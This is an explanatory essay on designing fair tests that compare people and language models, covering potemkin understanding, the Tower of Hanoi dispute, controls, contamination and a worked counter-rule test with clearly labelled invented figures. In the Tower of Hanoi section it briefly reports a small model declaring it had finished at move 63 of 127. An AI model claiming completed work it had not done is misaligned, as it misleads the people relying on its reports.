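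Some philosophers would say that nothing is left to discover once all the observations have been made. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes an imaginary community that lives with AI agents, studies and debates them, and gradually comes to speak of them as conscious, as people have come to speak of octopuses. According to the paper, nothing more needs to be said. The man will answer that the whole community could be mistaken, and no observation will show which side is right.

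But a claim can be true even if nobody can test it. The number of birds that flew over Stonehenge on a particular morning a thousand years ago was either odd or even, although no evidence of it survives. If the model has no experiences, the man is right about that whether or not anyone can check. Whether it has experiences could matter a great deal, since a being that can suffer deserves different treatment from one that cannot. He may go on believing that it has none and give reasons, as he does for believing that his colleague is conscious, but he can't report his belief as the result of a test.

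## Giving humans and language models equal conditions

Suppose someone claims that a language model does not understand ordinary concepts such as the haiku, a claim that evidence could count against. Colleagues could give a person and the model the same poetry exam and mark both by the same rules. But the same questions do not always test the same ability. A pupil who is hard of hearing may fail a spelling test that is read aloud without being bad at spelling. An examiner who trusts a short exam also relies on what she knows about the mistakes people make, and that knowledge may not apply to a model.

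### What a few right answers show

Someone who understands what a haiku is can define one, write one on any topic and tell haiku from other poems. No examiner could check every case, so we usually judge understanding from an answer or two. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that such a small test works for people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. For example, a person who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku.

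In their formal version of the argument, X is the set of all texts that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on everything in S must equal f*. So a person who judges every text in S correctly must have understood the concept.

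Suppose a haiku is any poem of three lines with 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and people get this wrong in only two ways. The colleagues show four poems, identified here by their syllable counts, and ask whether each is a haiku.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 | 5-8-5 | 4-6-4 | 5-7-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | no | no |
| A person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | no | yes | no | no |
| A person who thinks any three short lines will do | yes | yes | yes | yes |
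| An imagined model | yes | no | no | yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself, because both kinds of mistaken person accept it, so the examiner needs to ask people only that one question. The 4-6-4 poem is not a keystone by itself, because the person who believes the pattern is 5-8-5 correctly rejects it. The imagined model answers the 5-8-5 question correctly but still has the concept wrong, since it accepts a last line of six syllables.

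There are 2^4 = 16 ways to answer yes or no to four poems, and 15 of them contain a mistake. The keystone question detects eight of these. It is a good question for people only because nobody makes the other seven. Mancoridis and colleagues call a mistake like the imagined model's a potemkin, after the sham villages of Russian legend. They conclude that keystone questions are a valid test for models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models might have, is the same as F_h.

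That condition is stricter than necessary. The exam would still work if models had misunderstandings of their own, as long as each one led to a wrong answer on some keystone question. But nobody has a list of the ways models misunderstand haiku, and these may change with every new model, so the examiner cannot tell whether her questions would reveal them.

### Thirty-two concepts and seven models

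To see how often models fail in this way, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. They chose 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, for a total of 32 concepts. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each one, and the researchers judged 94.2 percent of the 224 definitions correct. A model that had defined a concept correctly then had to classify examples as genuine or not, generate examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept.

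| Task | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ for classifying because the researchers doubled the error rate on that task. A subject that guesses "yes" or "no" will be wrong half the time, and they wanted guessing to score 1. As a result, classifying has the highest reported rate even though the models made the fewest mistakes on it.

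The argument implies that people who can define a concept will seldom fail to use it correctly, but the researchers did not test any people on the same items. In response to the concern that the tasks may be too hard, they give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, such as GPT-4o's rhyme of "out" with "soft". These examples are persuasive, but the researchers picked them for that purpose, so we still do not know how many of the other mistakes people would also make.

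Some items look hard for anyone. One game theory task was to fill in a three-by-three payoff table so that a given number of outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. A student who can define the term might well need scrap paper and could still make a mistake. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory item that involved generating an example, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes generating or editing examples of psychological biases. For classifying biases, three psychologists judged each post from an internet forum, and the majority decided the right answer. The psychologists presumably knew the definitions, so how often one was in the minority would give a rough human error rate.

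Students can learn definitions by heart, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people. The researchers lengthened the exam by also requiring several correct classifications. Models that passed the longer exam did only modestly better on further questions, which suggests that the problem was not just a weak keystone.

They also checked whether models are consistent. Nine models wrote examples and non-examples of each concept, and later judged whether each of their own items was an example. GPT-4o was inconsistent in about 32 percent of cases, but o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out reasoning before they answer, were inconsistent in only about 2 percent. However, DeepSeek-R1 was no better than most of the others at generating examples and worse than most at editing them. Queloz and Beckmann would expect such uneven results if one network contains many mechanisms.

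Another experiment, which was automated, gave a failure rate of 0.62, again on a scale where guessing scores 1. Each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded its own answers. It also had to write slightly wrong answers and grade those. The researchers call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also miss its own mistakes. But if a model tries to make a right answer slightly wrong, accidentally leaves it right and then correctly grades it as right, the procedure counts this as a failure to understand the concept. The model has only failed to follow an instruction.

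All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so we can learn little about current ones from the rates. The argument about keystones does not depend on the rates, however. The items are public, so the colleagues could give them to a current model and to people who have first defined the concepts correctly. If the people failed nearly as often as the model, the man could not use the model's failures against it.

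### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence (what someone can do) from performance (what they do on a particular occasion). Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for language in 1965. For example, a tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar.

Researchers once thought that gibbons were bad at pulling strings to get food. In the 1960s Benjamin Beck noticed that the strings lay flat on the floor, where gibbons could not easily pick them up because their long, hooked hands are suited to swinging from branches. When he raised the strings, the gibbons solved the problem, so their earlier failures had come from the shape of their hands.

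Chaz Firestone, a psychologist, argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines often mistakenly put them under different constraints, and that researchers should make the constraints equal. Image-recognition programs, for example, sometimes label a patch of meaningless static as an animal. This looks absurd to a person, who would call it static, but the program has to choose from a fixed list of labels that does not include static. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people such images and asked them to pick the label a machine would give. People chose the machine's label at a rate well above chance. They could see some of what the program responded to, but nobody had previously made them choose from a list of labels.

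Instructions and practice matter as much. Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested whether people and language models could complete nested sentences with the right form of a verb. For example, "The farmers that the girl near the gates knows" should be followed by "are", not "is". The people received instructions and practised with feedback, while the models received only the test sentences. The models did worse than people on the hardest sentences. In a 2024 paper, Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind repeated the test on a language model, but first gave it a short prompt with a few examples, which contained much less than the human training. The model then did better than the people had. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they began, so the positive control might also have failed without practice.

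Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024) count overlooking such obstacles as one form of anthropocentric bias, the habit of treating the human case as the standard. For example, a model may assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, yet answer wrongly when asked which one is grammatical. The question also tests the ability to talk about grammar. They also describe a bias in which someone dismisses a competent model because it does the task differently from people. On this view, a model that adds by placing numbers on circles can be good at addition even though no child learns it that way.

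The man may object that anything would pass with enough help. He is right to be suspicious, so the colleagues should give both subjects the same help and check that it does not include the answer. In most tests it is harmless to include an example that shows the format of a reply, but an example that shows how to solve the problem turns the test into a test of pattern-following. That is acceptable only if the person sees the example too.

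Sugawara and Tsugita define understanding relative to a condition, which covers the skill, the data and the format of the input and output. A subject understands language under that condition if its test results make an average observer confident enough that it does. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 would then be answers to two different questions, since the harness differed. Sugawara and Tsugita similarly object that the octopus that taps the cable may have no good advice for an islander facing a bear, but many people would not know what to say either.

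### A horse, a dog and some bees

Scientists who study animals have long had to compare minds unlike their own, and they have both overestimated and underestimated them. Around 1904, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to answer sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans answered correctly only when he could see someone who knew the answer. Hans could not do arithmetic but was good at reading people. His questioners unintentionally tensed while he tapped and relaxed slightly when he reached the right number, which was his cue to stop.

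Trott uses the horse's name for any test that a subject can pass by simpler means than the ability in question, as BERT did by relying on telltale words. But a person testing a language model can also give it cues, as Hans's questioners did. If he rewords the question after each wrong answer and stops when the model gets it right, the result depends partly on his own knowledge of the answer. The same is true if he runs the model ten times and reports the best attempt. Pfungst prevented such cues by using questioners who did not know the answer. The colleagues can fix the wording and the number of attempts beforehand, and have somebody mark the answers without knowing who gave them.

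The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had proposed a more general safeguard in 1894. Under his rule, now known as Morgan's canon, researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one would account for it. Morgan's dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him discover the trick by accident and improve it over several weeks, but a visitor who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

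The canon is hard to apply to a language model because nobody has an agreed ranking of its abilities. For people, remembering ten thousand sums would be a greater feat than learning to add, but the reverse may be true for a machine. The colleagues can still ask what each explanation predicts. If the gate had been fitted with a new latch, a dog that understood latches should have coped better than one that knew a trick. The colleagues must also apply the canon to people, because people recite definitions and repeat opinions they have picked up.

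The primatologist Frans de Waal thought scientists had become too cautious about crediting animals with humanlike abilities. According to Gilestro, he coined the word "anthropodenial" for refusing to credit animals with such abilities whatever they do. De Waal argued that "if two related species act similarly under similar circumstances", the simplest explanation is that they have similar motives. This gives us good reason to think that a chimpanzee that kisses another after a fight is making up with it. The argument is harder to apply to language models, which are not related to us and learned their behaviour from our writing.

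Another mistake is to judge animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of what people do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner named this "anthropofabulation", and Gilestro also discusses it. For example, someone might say that a model does not reason because it relies on rules of thumb, although people rely on them much of the time too. The only reliable way to correct this mistake is to test some people.

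Good animal experiments show how to avoid both mistakes. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues trained bumblebees to roll a ball to a target for sugar water by letting them watch another bee do it. The demonstrator always moved a more distant ball, but when the observers were tested alone, they rolled the nearest one. Bees that only copied would have gone to the far ball, so this was evidence that they had learned something about the goal. The task was also one that a bee could physically do. The test for humans and language models likewise needs a task that suits the subject and a change that would expose copying.

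### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A dispute in 2025 concerned nearly all these points. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise in steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the best known of the four, the player moves a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another. The player must move one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

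A simple way to solve the Tower of Hanoi with n disks is to move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target peg, then the n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which works out to 2^n − 1. Five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

The researchers tested five models that write out their reasoning, giving each 25 attempts at each level. All five did well on small puzzles but failed almost completely on larger ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks but began to fail at eight, which need 255 moves. As the models neared the point where they failed, they also wrote less reasoning, although most had plenty of room left. When the researchers put the method for solving the puzzle in the prompt, the models failed at about the same point. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises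 beyond a certain complexity.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments measured something other than reasoning. (By Lawsen's account, Claude Opus wrote most of the reply.) Each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write, so a solution with 15 disks needs about 330,000 tokens, and the models had a limit of 64,000. Some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the original experiments included such puzzles and scored the models as failing them.

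The objection about River Crossing was correct. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs from a revised version of their paper, though they describe the problem as a change in the puzzle's dynamics. They point out that the models were already failing at the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves.

The objection about length is weaker. They have also dropped the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks, but eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit. The models made illegal moves, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, whereas a model that stopped to save space would leave a short list of correct moves. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports a similar case in which Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempted seven disks. It played correctly up to move 22, made an illegal move at 23, and wrote at move 63 of the required 127 that it had finished. In the one-pass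 trials of *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no model cut its answer short.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so that length could not be the obstacle, and the model still struggled at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. But on solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model managed as many as 100 pairs with a boat for four. Size was a poor measure of difficulty, since the hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, which allows very few safe crossings.

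Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves. They nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models could state the method, but not that they had worked it out, because the program is a standard exercise in computing textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues say that they wanted to test whether the models could carry out the steps, and compare letting a model use tools to letting a student use software to do integrals. Both sides have a point, but Lawsen's test measures knowledge of a method, while theirs measures whether a model can execute it reliably.

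### Why small slips look like a collapse

A person or model that makes occasional slips will fail suddenly as the Tower of Hanoi grows, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves and a single illegal move spoils the whole solution. If a subject gets each move right with probability p, it gets L moves right in a row with probability p^L. The table assumes one slip per 200 moves, or p = 0.995.

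| Disks | Moves | Chance of no slip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

This subject is equally accurate on every move, yet its score falls from 86 percent to almost zero when five disks are added. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. It reports sudden drops in accuracy, often of more than 50 percent, beyond a certain difficulty. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues had predicted that genuine reasoning would decline gradually and that pattern matching would collapse, but they also give the formula p^L and observe that it leads to a sharp collapse. A sudden drop on the Tower of Hanoi therefore does not distinguish a reasoner who makes occasional mistakes from a system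 that only matches patterns.

Slips do not explain every failure. At one slip in 200 moves, a subject would complete an 11-move River Crossing about 95 percent of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong by the fifth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few such puzzles in training. They also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and it still collapsed at eight disks. To tell a bad plan from a slip, evaluators need to see where each error occurs. *LEAD* (2026) describes one method, in which the model receives the best strategy and must write down each move and the resulting position, so an evaluator can tell a wrong choice from a mistake in tracking the disks.

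If slips are the problem, a system that catches them should do much better. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, report that theirs solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It made a fresh request to a language model for each move, supplied only the information needed for that step, and discarded badly formed answers. It repeated the request until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability p, the errors are independent and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer wins with probability

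1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves, so the chance of any mistake in a million moves is about 1 percent. Without voting, a single run would probably fail within a few hundred moves.

A fairly small model was enough for this, so a failure at eight disks does not show that a network cannot carry out the steps. But people had divided the task into steps beforehand, and the model did not have to plan. Meyerson and colleagues leave the question of whether models really think to philosophers. Their result is about the whole system, which can be more reliable than its parts, just as an office with good procedures can be more reliable than any of its clerks.

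### Fifteen disks for a person

*The Illusion of Thinking* did not test people, so we do not know at what difficulty their accuracy would have collapsed. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks needs 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 moves. At one move a second, without breaks, an adult would need a little over nine hours. If she wrote each move down, as the models did, at five seconds a move, she would need more than 45 hours. Even if she got only one move in a thousand wrong, she would make about 33 mistakes, and her chance of making none would be about 6 in 10^15, but nobody would conclude from this that she could not think.

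She would also have advantages that the models lacked. With real disks, she can see the position and take back an illegal move, such as putting a large disk on a small one. A model that lists its moves in one go has to keep track of the position in its own text, and one illegal move fails the whole attempt. To make the conditions equal, the colleagues could either have her dictate the moves without disks or paper, or show the model the position after every move and let it correct mistakes. Dictation mostly tests memory, so they should choose whichever option suits the man's claim.

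Most adults would work out the pattern with three or four disks, explain it, and refuse to do the rest. If the man accepts this as proof that a person understands the puzzle, to be consistent he must accept the same explanation from a model, unless he has reason to think it was reciting. The woman may have read about the puzzle too. A better test for both would start five disks in a random legal arrangement. There are 3^5 = 243 such arrangements, and moving all the disks to a chosen peg never takes more than 31 moves. The textbook list of moves no longer works, but someone who understands the method can adapt it, and the solution is short enough that a slip is unlikely to decide the result.

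### Contamination and human baselines

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. Comparing models' results with people's can sometimes reveal contamination. Shojaee and colleagues compared results on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school pupils. People did better on the 2025 exam, so it was probably easier, but the models did worse on it. The models may have seen some of the 2024 questions in training, but this result doesn't prove it, because the 2025 exam may have contained more of what models find hard.

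The man can fairly object if a model has already seen the exact test questions, as he would if his colleague had. To avoid this, Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended. Puzzles with random starting positions can serve the same purpose.

A score for "humans" also needs explaining, because it may come from experts, the average adult or the best of ten volunteers. The last two can be very different, as ARC-AGI-3 has shown. The people tested should have a reason to try, because someone who is paid the same for any answer may click through a dull test. Ordinary adults are the relevant comparison for the man's claim, since he says that people can think, not just experts.

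### A checklist

Sugawara and Tsugita offer a checklist of 16 questions for designing tests of language understanding. The colleagues can use just six of them to compare one person with one model, and should answer those in writing before seeing any results.

| Condition | What to decide | What would make the comparison unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Give both subjects the same explanation of the task and of what counts as success. | The person can ask what a question means and the model cannot. |
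| Practice | Give both the same number of worked examples and the same feedback. | The person has a training session and the model starts cold. |
| Tools | Allow paper, notes, a calculator or a computer to both or to neither. | The person can see the disks while the model must remember them. |
| Time | Set limits that let each finish, and fix the number of attempts. | The model's answer runs past its token limit, or the tester keeps only its best try. |
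| Contamination | Use new questions, and ask what each subject has seen before. | One subject has already met the answers. |
| Human baseline | Test ordinary adults on the same items, and report their average and their spread. | The tester assumes that people would get everything right. |

A minute of a person's time has no exact equivalent in tokens, and a model cannot write on paper. When the colleagues cannot make a condition equal, they can run the test with and without it and report both scores. If the model fails only when it has nowhere to write, the man has learned something about its memory. He has much better evidence for his claim if the model fails under every condition in which his colleague succeeds.

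## The whole procedure run on a person, a rock and a language model

The colleagues can now combine the pieces into one procedure. It is based on the literature but is not an established standard, so someone using other sources might reasonably word or order the steps differently.

1. Fix the claim, in words that some result could contradict.
2. Name the system, with its version, settings, tools and harness.
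3. Choose a criterion that bears on the claim and that meets Gilestro's three constraints.
4. State the passing result in advance, and say who will change their mind if it occurs.
5. Run both controls. If the adult fails or the rock passes, repair the test and start again.
6. Match the conditions, using the checklist. If this changes the test, repeat step 5.
7. Run the model as many times as agreed, and keep every result.
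8. Update, by as much as the result warrants and no more.

Suppose the man settles on the claim that language models cannot work out the consequences of a rule they have never seen. His colleague should ask whether the model will be told the rule or must discover it, because this can greatly change how well it does. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 70 text games with hidden rules, such as one in which lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the games when it had to discover the rules, and 69 when it was given a short description of how the game worked and how to win, but no strategy. The man's claim is about working out consequences, so he agrees that the model should be told the rule.

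Step 2 needs to name the harness (the software around the model) as well as the product, because *Twin* (2026) reports that one model's score on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 7.8 to 93.3 percent depending on the harness. The man chooses a current chatbot with its usual settings but no tools, since a program it wrote might solve the task for it.

### A game with counters

The criterion is whether the subject can apply an invented set of rules. In one such set, five counters lie in a row, each red, blue or green. On every turn, the player looks at the leftmost counter.

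- If it is red, move it to the right-hand end.
- If it is blue, change it to green.
- If it is green, change it to red and then reverse the whole row.

The question is what the row looks like after three turns. Suppose it starts as red, green, blue, blue, red. The first turn moves the red counter at the front to the end, which gives green, blue, blue, red, red. On the second turn, the green counter becomes red and the row reverses, which gives red, red, blue, blue, red. The third turn moves the red counter at the front to the end, which gives the final row of red, blue, blue, red, red.

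These rules need no knowledge of the world. *KORGym* (2025) formally requires each rule to be complete in itself. Background knowledge may help or hinder the subject, but the subject must not rely mainly on it. The colleagues could also include rules that conflict with what people expect. For example, in one game in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), an employee gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch.

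They invent eight sets of rules and choose three starting rows for each, which makes 24 problems. Every subject gets each problem in three versions, for 72 questions. At a minute per question, an adult would need an hour and twelve minutes.

The original version uses the counters. The second keeps the logic but changes the story, so the counters become robins, finches and crows on a wire, and a robin at the left end flies to the right. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) does the same with well-known logic puzzles. The third changes one rule so that the answer is different. If a green counter becomes blue instead of red, the row above ends as red, blue, blue, blue, red. Adults must take all three versions too, because *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in a problem about everyday causes can mislead people and models in similar ways.

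To pass, a subject must get at least 16 of the 24 problems right in every version. An adult who gets 85 percent of the problems right would pass about 98 times in 100. One who gets 73 percent right would pass about 56 times in 100, so the colleagues should try the problems on several adults before they set the pass mark. A subject answering at random would get about one problem in 243 right, because there are 3^5 = 243 possible rows.

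The table gives invented figures to show what different outcomes would look like. Nobody has run this test.

| Subject (invented figures) | Original | New story | One rule changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 21 | 20 | 20 | Pass |
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fail |
| Random responder | 0 | 1 | 0 | Fail |
| Program written for the counter game | 24 | 0 | 24 | Fail |
| Language model that applies the rules | 23 | 22 | 22 | Pass |
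| Language model that relies on a similar puzzle | 18 | 8 | 4 | Fail |

The program in the fourth row is a harder control than the rock. A competent programmer could write it in an afternoon, and it would never make a mistake with counters. It would have passed if the test had not included a new story about birds, which it could not read. The model in the last row did well at first because the original rules resembled a puzzle in its training data. When a rule changed, it kept giving the old answers.

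If a model passes, the man must give up his claim that no language model can do this. If it fails, he has evidence only about that model.

### What real studies have found

The closest published comparison with an average human score is *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its program generates short arguments from unrelated sentences, many of them false, and the subject must say whether a further statement is true, false or uncertain if the premises hold. For example, if the premises imply that doors are not solid, the correct answer for "doors are solids" is "false". The test has 1,050 questions, and guessing scores 33.3 percent. The researchers recruited 18 people online, gave them seven questions each, and later added newer models.

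| Subject | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9% |
| Human average | 73.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

With only 18 people, the true human average could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 80 percent. On the 42 questions that people answered, only DeepSeek R1 beat the human average by a statistically significant margin. Four of the 18 people got all seven of their questions right.

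The researchers also removed the premises and asked GPT-4 the questions alone. It scored 33.7 percent, almost exactly chance, so it could not answer from general knowledge. They later found a flaw in the test. The statement or its negation always appears somewhere in the premises when the answer is "true" or "false", but not when the answer is "uncertain". A simple rule that uses this pattern and one other clue about wording scores 79.6 percent without any reasoning, which is better than the average person.

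GPT-5.5 scored nine points more than that rule, so the clues alone do not explain its result. But testing a rock or a random responder would not have revealed the problem, so the colleagues should try to beat their own test with simple tricks before they use it. For example, always repeating the starting row would give the right answer for five red counters, which never change under the rules above, so they should leave that row out.

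*JustLogic* also tests something slightly different from the man's claim. Its premises are new, but the ways of reasoning from them are in every logic textbook and were listed in the models' instructions. DiG-bench comes closer because its rules are new and most of its games are private. Gemini's 69 wins out of 70 are strong evidence against the claim, although a game counted as won if any of Gemini's attempts succeeded. *Witness* (2026) found much the same for Anthropic's Opus 5 on eight puzzle games. When given the rules in writing, Opus 5 solved every level tested in all 40 runs, but another model still had considerable difficulty.

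The man would have had better support in 2025. *SPaRC* (2025) reported that people solved 98 percent of its path puzzles, while the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 15.8 percent. The human figure came from majority votes among three people, which somewhat overstates how well individuals do. If each person were right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right 97.2 percent of the time. This effect is far too small to explain the gap between people and the model.

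The man might instead claim that models are worse than people at discovering rules. DiG-bench does not settle this. Each game was won at the first attempt by at least one person, while the best single model, Opus 5, won 50 games. But that compares one model with the best of many people, most of them keen on puzzles. If we take the best model for each game, the models won 57. *A2RBench* (2026) reports an average human score. On 108 tasks with abstract rules, 15 university students and doctoral researchers averaged 68.5 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 39.8 percent. This supports his new claim, but only for Gemini 3 Pro, which already has successors. He should define the new claim before testing it, as carefully as he defined the old one.

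### A sleeping adult, a child, a bee and two machines

An awake adult and a rock are easy controls, but harder cases show more clearly what a criterion measures. The table below applies seven criteria to eight subjects, and "yes" means the subject counts as thinking. The answers for the language model combine the best results from several current systems. Nobody has run most of these tests on the sleeper, the child, the bee or the two simple machines, so their answers are based on how each test works.

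| Criterion | Awake adult | Sleeping adult | Child of four | Bee | Thermostat | Calculator | Rock | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converses like an adult | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Earns more reward than a rock | yes | no | yes | yes | unclear | unclear | no | yes |
| Is easiest to predict from beliefs and desires | yes | yes | yes | yes | unclear | unclear | no | yes |
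| Scores 50% on unfamiliar video games | borderline | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Applies invented rules | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Is adding by a sound inner process | yes, if awake adults work as we assume | no | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Has a living brain | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

Some of these answers are unacceptable. A four-year-old fails four of the seven tests, though nobody believes she cannot think. By the inner-process criterion, the calculator thinks and a child who has not learned to add does not. The rewards criterion gives the same result for a sleeping adult as for a rock, and its results depend on the choice of reference machine.

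The criterion in the bottom row gives the answers most people would accept for the first seven subjects. But all the thinkers among them are animals, so having a heartbeat would fit those answers equally well. To test this criterion, the colleagues would need something that has a living brain but cannot think, such as a person in an irreversible coma, or a thinker without a brain, and they were trying to find out whether the language model is such a thinker.

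The child's failures reflect the tests as much as her abilities. She cannot read the rules or keep track of three turns, but she might manage one turn with real counters if somebody explained it aloud. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, made this kind of allowance for children aged seven to nine by explaining the task aloud. They gave the children puzzles such as "if *a b* changes to *a c*, what does *g h* change to?" (The answer is *g i*.) They then set the same puzzles in Greek letters and in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols.

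The children scored 62, 66 and 67 percent on the three alphabets, and adults scored close to 90 percent on each. GPT-4o scored 85 percent on the familiar alphabet, then 63 and 48 on the other two. If the colleagues had used only the familiar alphabet and set a pass mark of two thirds, GPT-4o would have passed and the average child would have failed. The fall in GPT-4o's score is better evidence about whether it could transfer what it knew. But the researchers limited the models to ten tokens per answer, which left no room to work through the problem, and these models are now well out of date.

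The bee is harder to judge because people disagree about whether it thinks. Its brain has about a million neurons, and Gilestro recalls that scientists once thought it too simple for anything beyond reflexes. Besides the bees that rolled the nearest ball instead of copying the demonstrator, he mentions reports of apparent play, techniques that spread from bee to bee, and biased decisions like those that accompany moods in vertebrates. None of this appears in the table, where the bee fails every test that needs words or keys. A fair test would hide sugar according to a new rule, then change the rule. If bees adapted without fresh training, that would be some evidence of thinking, even to people who call them reflex machines.

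The thermostat and the calculator show the opposite error. The question for the thermostat is whether it has a goal, and for the calculator whether one ability is enough. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that IQ tests assume the subject is not just a collection of methods for answering IQ questions. This is true of people, but a machine could be just such a collection, and the paper cites Sanghi and Dowe (2003) on a program that could pass such tests. A machine of this kind might be next to useless at anything else. So a pass means more when the subject did not know in advance what kind of question to expect.

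### Capacity and activity

A sleeping adult gets the same score as the rock on every test that requires a reply, but we would wake her and test her again before concluding that she cannot think. The claim that AI *cannot* think is also about a capacity, which we can only infer from the activity a test records.

This does not show that thinking itself is a capacity. Working out where the counters end up is something a person does at a particular time. In dreamless sleep she still has the capacity to think, but she is presumably not thinking. Gilestro defines intelligence as a capacity, so on his definition she is as intelligent asleep as awake.

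A subject has the capacity now if it would succeed after a change that does not itself supply the ability. Without this limit, the rock would have the capacity too, because many rocks contain silicon that engineers could refine and make into chips that run a language model. The engineers would be supplying the ability, so the rock does not qualify. The sleeper does, because an alarm clock would wake them without teaching them anything about counters. The four-year-old can learn to apply the rules but cannot apply them yet.

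Between requests, a language model's parameters sit in a computer's memory and it computes nothing. It isn't thinking during that time, whether or not it thinks when it answers, but this is no more evidence that it can't think than sleep is evidence that a person can't. The harness is harder to classify. If it only keeps the model's notes, it is like the paper we would give a person, but if it contains its designers' own method for solving the puzzles, it supplies part of the ability.

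### How far belief should move

If the model passes the counter test, the man's claim about new rules is false. He may still doubt that the model thinks, but the result should change how strongly he doubts it. To calculate the change with Bayes' rule, he needs to say how likely a pass would be if the model thinks and how likely it would be if the model does not.

Say that he starts with a 10 percent probability that the model thinks, and considers a pass five times likelier if it does. Imagine 1,000 systems like this one, of which 100 think. If half of the thinkers pass and a tenth of the others do, then 50 thinkers and 90 non-thinkers pass. The probability that a system that passed is a thinker is

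50 / (50 + 90) ≈ 36%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. His starting odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying by five gives 5 to 9, which is again about 36 percent. So he may still believe that the model probably doesn't think, but he should be much less sure than before. If the model had failed, his probability would have dropped to about 6 percent, because 50 thinkers and 810 others fail among the 1,000 systems.

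His colleague may object to the figure of five, and the arithmetic cannot show which of them is right. But they can now narrow their disagreement to that one number and look for evidence about how often systems that do not think pass such tests.

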